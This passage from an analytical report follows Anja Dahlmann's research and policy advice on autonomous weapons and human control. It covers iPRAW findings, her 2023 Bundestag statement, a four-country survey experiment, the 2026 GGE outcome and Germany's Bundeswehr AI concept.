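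The panel replied that such national reviews were not enough. iPRAW's *Focus on National Regulations on LAWS and Military AI* (2021) compared the United States, Russia, China, Japan, and Germany together with the EU. It found few rules that dealt directly with autonomous weapons, and large differences in how seriously states reviewed new ones. Tests designed for ordinary weapons might also miss problems in software and training data. These findings are strong evidence against relying on national reviews alone, but they support a treaty less strongly, since states that review their weapons carelessly might also apply a treaty carelessly.

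Supporters of autonomy also say that it makes attacks more precise. In its 2019 statement, iPRAW asked governments for examples in which autonomy had improved the choice of target, which is different from hitting a chosen target accurately.

The panel was critical from the start of what it called "boxed autonomy", in which a machine is given a task with a fixed area, time and type of target. Limits on time and area reduce the possible damage, but they don't make the machine more predictable. If civilians enter the area or a fighter surrenders, the machine has to notice and respond correctly, and the panel did not believe that the methods of 2017 could do this. People in the defence industry have objected that delegating a limited task is ordinary command, since an officer who orders soldiers to hold a road doesn't approve every shot. But soldiers can usually recognise when civilians arrive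 or a fighter surrenders, and they are personally responsible for what they do.

The commander also remains responsible, but the SWP authors thought this made sense only if the commander could foresee the weapon's effects. They accepted something close to boxed autonomy for MANTIS. They therefore disagree with industry about how complex the surroundings can be before preset limits are no longer enough. Better recognition software would strengthen industry's position by making such limits workable in more complex surroundings, but it would not answer the argument about dignity.

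### The Foreign Office's money

Germany was paying for a panel that advised all members of the GGE while negotiating there itself. Its role also went beyond funding. The University of Glasgow's *Shaping the global regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an account of its law professor Robin Geiß's influence, reports that SWP set up the panel "in collaboration with" the ministry. Geiß was a member of the panel who also advised the Foreign Office and spoke for its position at a G7 meeting.

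The panel declared that its findings did not represent the position of any government, and there is no evidence that the ministry changed or blocked any report. The panel's staff also criticised German policy in public. In 2022 Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues complained that Germany still had no national position on autonomous weapons. They also objected that France and Germany spoke only of "lethal" weapons, since non-lethal ones can cause great suffering too.

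The panel and the German delegation, however, held similar views on human control. Both emphasised knowledge of the weapon and its surroundings, and both let the context determine how much control was necessary. The panel may have influenced the ministry, or the two may have drawn on the same small group of experts. Not all the panel's members were natural allies of the government, though. Sauer argued in *Stepping back from the brink* for a legally binding duty of human control, and he belonged to a scientists' committee that had co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Dahlmann and her two colleagues pointed out in 2021 that Germany's promise to outlaw autonomous weapons did not necessarily mean a legally binding ban.

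## Advising parliament and the public from IFSH's Berlin office

As head of the Berlin office, Dahlmann had to present research from across the institute to politicians, including work outside her own field, such as chemical weapons and cybersecurity. The office's own staff consists of the head, the coordinator Theres Klose, who also manages events, and a student assistant. Researchers from other IFSH projects also work there and supply much of the expertise.

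### Closed briefings and public events

Many of the office's events are by invitation only. At a Parliamentary Briefing, IFSH researchers talk to members of the Bundestag and their staff about a current issue, such as the effects of nuclear weapons or the security risks of chatbots, and recommend what parliament could do. A shorter format, Kurz Erklärt ("briefly explained"), is also open to ministry officials and covers one fairly technical topic at a time, such as what satellite images can and can't reveal. Participants later receive a summary with policy options. For an IFSH Briefing, the office brings academics, think tank researchers and officials together to discuss new research. Panel discussions are open to the public. According to IFSH, the staff also follow events in parliament and approach politicians directly.

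In private briefings, politicians can ask basic questions without embarrassment and officials can speak more freely. But these meetings leave little public record, so outsiders can't tell whether a briefing changed anyone's mind.

It is also hard to say which events were Dahlmann's. One briefing dealt with Russia's suspension of New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The suspension came in February 2023, so the briefing probably took place while she was running the office. IFSH gives more detail for 2025, but her post was on pause from 11 March. After the federal election, the office invited new members of parliament to breakfasts on the future of the nuclear order, the defence of the Baltic states and active cyber defence. In May, around 60 people joined an online debate on China's military build-up. These events give an idea of the office's usual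 scale, but they were her colleagues' work.

### The 2023 statement to the Bundestag

On 8 May 2023, the Bundestag's subcommittee on disarmament, arms control and non-proliferation held a public hearing on the future of arms control worldwide. Dahlmann submitted a written statement the next day, in her own name rather than on behalf of IFSH. It deals only with autonomous weapons, because she saw a need and an opportunity for new arms control there.

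Older treaties often limit the number of tanks or the range of missiles. Dahlmann explained that rules on autonomous weapons would instead concern the role of people in military decisions. States would have to settle which decisions a person must make in which situation, and where help from a machine is useful. She supported requiring human control because it makes it possible to hold somebody legally and morally responsible for a decision, and because it reduces the risk of escalation before or during a war.

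This approach fits the problem better than a list of banned machines, but compliance is harder to check than it is for tanks, which inspectors can count. Nobody can tell from the outside of a drone how long its operator looked at the target, or whether there was an operator.

Dahlmann also wrote that the aim was not to invent new rules. That may reassure governments that worry about losing military options, but Russia and the United States use a similar argument against a treaty, saying there is no need to negotiate if the rules already exist. The disagreement is about whether existing law is clear enough, for instance on how long before an attack a person may judge the target.

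She thought the proposals at the CCW were promising and lacked only consensus. Several groups of states had submitted papers on how to turn human control into rules, and she saw clear similarities between them. In July 2022 Germany, France and five other European countries had suggested prohibiting fully autonomous weapons and regulating autonomy below that threshold. How much this would prohibit depends on the definition of "fully autonomous". If it covers only weapons that involve no human at any point, hardly any army would have to give up any weapons.

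She also mentioned that 70 states led by Austria had used the UN General Assembly to press for more substantial results in the CCW. She took this as a hint that the talks might move to another forum, though she didn't recommend moving them. The General Assembly can start negotiations by majority vote, so Russia could not block them there. But Russia could still refuse to join the resulting treaty, and so could the other countries most likely to build the weapons.

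### What she asked of Germany

The statement is most critical of Germany itself. The Foreign Office and the defence ministry put together the German position in the CCW, but they had little national policy to base it on. Dahlmann wrote that this policy was essentially two sentences in the governing parties' coalition agreement.

Other countries had done more to address the subject publicly. The United States had issued its directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and updated it in 2023. In France an ethics commission had published a comprehensive report, and in Britain a House of Lords committee was looking into the subject. Dahlmann did not necessarily agree with these documents, but she argued that parliament and the public can only debate a policy once somebody has written it down.

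She therefore repeated her 2019 recommendation that Germany define human control, this time with more emphasis on industry. Germany was already taking part in arms projects with autonomous functions, and the companies were largely free to decide whether and how to give people a role. Their choices are hard to reverse. If an engineer designs a screen that shows only a box around a suspected tank, the operator can't see the people standing next to it. The choice of training data affects what the software will recognise years later. For this reason she wanted requirements for a weapon's design as well as its use, as iPRAW had.

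She suggested that the policy could take the form of a Bundeswehr strategy paper on which autonomous functions it wanted, how it would use them and what people would still do. She also thought it could help if the Bundestag took a position. She wrote that the public debate should be broad and shouldn't take ten years or depend mainly on the defence ministry, as the one on armed drones had. The policy would give parliament more influence, set a red line for arms projects and help Germany contribute to international rules.

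The short statement calls on Germany to decide which decisions must stay with people, but it doesn't propose where to draw that red line. This is understandable for a hearing on arms control in general, and iPRAW had already published more detailed requirements. Still, a member of parliament who read only the statement would not have learned which position Germany should take.

### Essays, briefs and a conference on nuclear weapons

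In her other writing since 2021, Dahlmann has often discussed autonomous weapons as part of a wider argument about security policy. In 2021 she published suggestions for Germany's incoming government with three colleagues, including Ulrich Kühn, who heads IFSH's research on arms control and new technologies. The four called for a defensive nuclear doctrine, human control over autonomous weapons and fewer arms exports. In 2022 she and Kühn wrote a policy brief on the place of arms control in Germany's planned National Security Strategy, according to IFSH.

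The same year, she wrote "AI Will Kill Us All: The Truth behind the Myth", a nine-page essay for *encore*, an annual magazine on internet and society research. Its readers are more likely to know about platforms and data protection than about the law of war. The title refers to a popular fear of AI in general, but most of her work is about particular weapons and the people who use them.

In a 2024 policy brief, Dahlmann and Sina Brauer, a student assistant at the Berlin office, argue that arms control must be consistently feminist to make the world more just and peaceful. Feminist approaches to arms control look at whom weapons harm and who gets to take part in decisions about them.

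Rohrbach (2026) points out in *Maschine am Abzug*, a guest article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, that facial recognition works less well for women and people of colour, so an autonomous weapon that used it might attack them by mistake more often. Better training data could reduce this risk, but would not determine who takes part when governments decide what error rate is acceptable.

Also in 2024, Dahlmann moderated a discussion on nuclear weapons at a Foreign Office conference in Berlin on AI and weapons of mass destruction, which about 190 experts attended. On the final panel, she summed up the debate by saying that AI can support military decisions and help verify disarmament, but can also speed up warfare and leave people less able to intervene when something goes wrong. According to IFSH, she saw the beginnings of regulation in political declarations on the responsible use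 of AI but thought they needed more work. Her concern about speed also applies to autonomous weapons, but an uncaught error involving nuclear weapons could do far more damage.

### An experiment on public opinion

"Mind over Metal", which Dahlmann wrote with Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, examines whether voters care about human control of weapons. It was published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2026. In a survey experiment, the team randomly gave respondents in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China different versions of a text. If one group then supported a weapon more than another, the difference in the text was the likely cause. The team registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a striking result afterwards.

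People often oppose autonomous weapons in surveys, but in earlier experiments in the United States, support depended on the circumstances. Those experiments were limited because nearly all the respondents were American and the target was often a terrorist group, which may have made people more willing to approve. The new study therefore varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. It also varied what respondents learned about targeting risks, such as a weapon misidentifying its target.

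Information about risk affected opinion similarly in all four countries, according to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Peace Research Center Prague's summary of the study. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or a state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall than those in the other three countries.

The summary omits the number of respondents and the size of the effects. With a small sample, the researchers could have missed a real difference between the two enemies. A shift of two percentage points after reading about risks would also matter much less politically than a shift of twenty. The higher support in China calls for more caution than the other results, because researchers cannot assign people to countries at random. It may reflect trust in the government or reluctance to criticise the army in a survey, as well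 as views on these weapons. In all four countries, people were judging an imagined attack, not a real one with pictures of the victims.

The findings are awkward for the argument about human dignity that Dahlmann and Dickow made in 2019. Someone who accepts that argument should not care much about error rates. If information about risk changes people's answers, at least some of them are weighing consequences instead. The argument may still be right, but campaigners who rely on it alone may find public opposition weakens as the weapons improve.

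In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI for *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026). Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Support for military AI in general depended more on whether people thought AI was beneficial, while moral opposition to lethal autonomy mattered mainly for that use.

### Geneva in the autumn of 2026

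In early September 2026 the GGE agreed on a final report on three years of work, which n-tv's *UNO erzielt Fortschritt bei Beschränkung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* (2026) described as a first success. The report centres on a set of elements for an instrument "without prejudging its nature". These elements are not currently binding, and they could become a treaty or remain voluntary guidelines.

Governments reached this agreement by cutting and weakening parts of the text. According to Rohrbach, the American and Russian delegations attacked even wording that had seemed settled for years. The final text no longer refers to ethical standards or explicitly to human rights. Negotiators also removed a requirement that a person check targets generated by AI, and they weakened or cut passages on existing law, including one on when a software update means a weapon needs a new legal review. Rohrbach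 wants a ban and concentrates on what was lost, so her article is not a balanced account of the whole text.

Even so, the deletions affect issues Dahlmann has worked on for years. Without the reference to ethics, the text offers less support for the argument from dignity. The deleted check on AI-generated targets would have addressed the assistance systems that she and Dickow thought the debate neglected. A software update can change a weapon's behavior as much as a new component can, so an army that skips the review may no longer know how its weapon will behave.

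The Review Conference in November only let the GGE continue drafting until 2028. The Peruvian chair of the responsible committee had proposed drafting a new protocol by that year, and halfway through the week Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states supporting binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), negotiators insisted that the outcome was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still work.

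Dahlmann's 2023 assessment that the ideas exist but consensus is missing therefore still holds. The case for moving to another forum is now somewhat stronger, because so many governments want binding rules and the CCW has again failed to start negotiating them. But the new deadline gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until 2028.

### The German position

Germany has moved closer to what Dahlmann asked for, at least on paper. In its 2026 AI concept for the Bundeswehr, the defence ministry states that Germany has committed itself to "context-appropriate" human judgement and control over the use of weapons. The ministry also distinguishes human control from human interaction, so a weapon can count as under human control even when it attacks without anyone pressing a button.

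In *Autonome Waffen*, an article for the investigative newsroom Correctiv, Eckert (2026) asked the ministry what this means in practice. A spokeswoman replied that the decision to use military force remains with people, but that the use of partly autonomous functions depends on the individual case. For example, she said, a ship's defences could fight off incoming missiles, drones or attack boats on their own once a person has approved it. A weapon could also lay down suppressive fire on enemy positions, without further human interaction, to rescue soldiers who are cut off.

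The ship example is close to the air defence system MANTIS, whose automatic mode Dahlmann and her SWP colleagues had accepted in many contexts. Attack boats are a harder case than missiles because they have people on board. The suppressive fire is more troubling still, and the ministry's example leaves open whether a soldier or the software picks the positions. If a soldier does, it resembles ordinary artillery, but if the software does, a machine is choosing to fire at people, which the argument from dignity rules out.

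Eckert sees a loosening of German policy. In 2020 the government told the Left party's parliamentary group that a person must decide on, control and take responsibility for the use of a weapon. The change is probably smaller than it looks, because Germany had told the GGE years earlier that an operator does not need constant physical control. But the ministry would not say which steps of an attack a person must carry out, the question Dahlmann raised in her statement to the Bundestag. Without an answer, the concept can't serve as the red line for arms projects that she wanted.

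The lawyers in parliament's research service also think that existing law does not prescribe which decisions a person must be involved in, according to the conclusions quoted by Wiegold (2026) in *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen*. In their view, what matters is that the attack complies with the law in the end, and how much human intervention this takes depends largely on the technology. Their study, the Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), completed on 6 November, lists criteria for human control such as understanding the system and being able to intervene, much as iPRAW had.

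That contradicts Dahlmann and Dickow, who had argued that a person must make the decision because the law addresses people. In a way it also helps her, because if existing law does not guarantee human control, governments that want it have to agree on it separately. They would have to do so fairly soon, since by the study's reasoning the law requires less human intervention as the weapons improve.

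This applies to weapons the Bundeswehr is already testing. In November 2026 it tested the HX-2, a loitering munition made by the German company Helsing, in Lithuania. The software performs much of the search for a target, and an operator confirms the target. If the enemy jams the connection, the munition can complete its final approach alone. The research service considers attacks without a connection conceivable if time and area are tightly limited and people can establish beforehand, with sufficient probability, that the attack will be lawful. Frank Sauer, Dahlmann's co-author on MARA, concludes that such munitions pose no control problem when soldiers use them correctly.

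He may well be right about a munition that flies its last stretch towards a tank an operator has just seen. But the operator's confirmation is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Israeli soldiers checked each person whom the AI system Lavender had marked as a target in Gaza, but they reportedly spent only 20 seconds on each and often checked only whether the person was male. To prevent control in name only, Germany would have to specify what operators see and how long they have to decide. Dahlmann had warned against leaving such design choices to companies.

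Dahlmann had also wanted parliament and the public to shape the policy. But so far the ministry has written the concept. The research service's study was requested by a single member of the Bundestag and became public only through press reports on 24 November. A week before those reports, the legal scholar Marxsen (2026) had called for a more precise definition of human control and for Germany to work hard for international rules, in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*. Dahlmann had asked the Bundestag for much the same thing three and a half years earlier.
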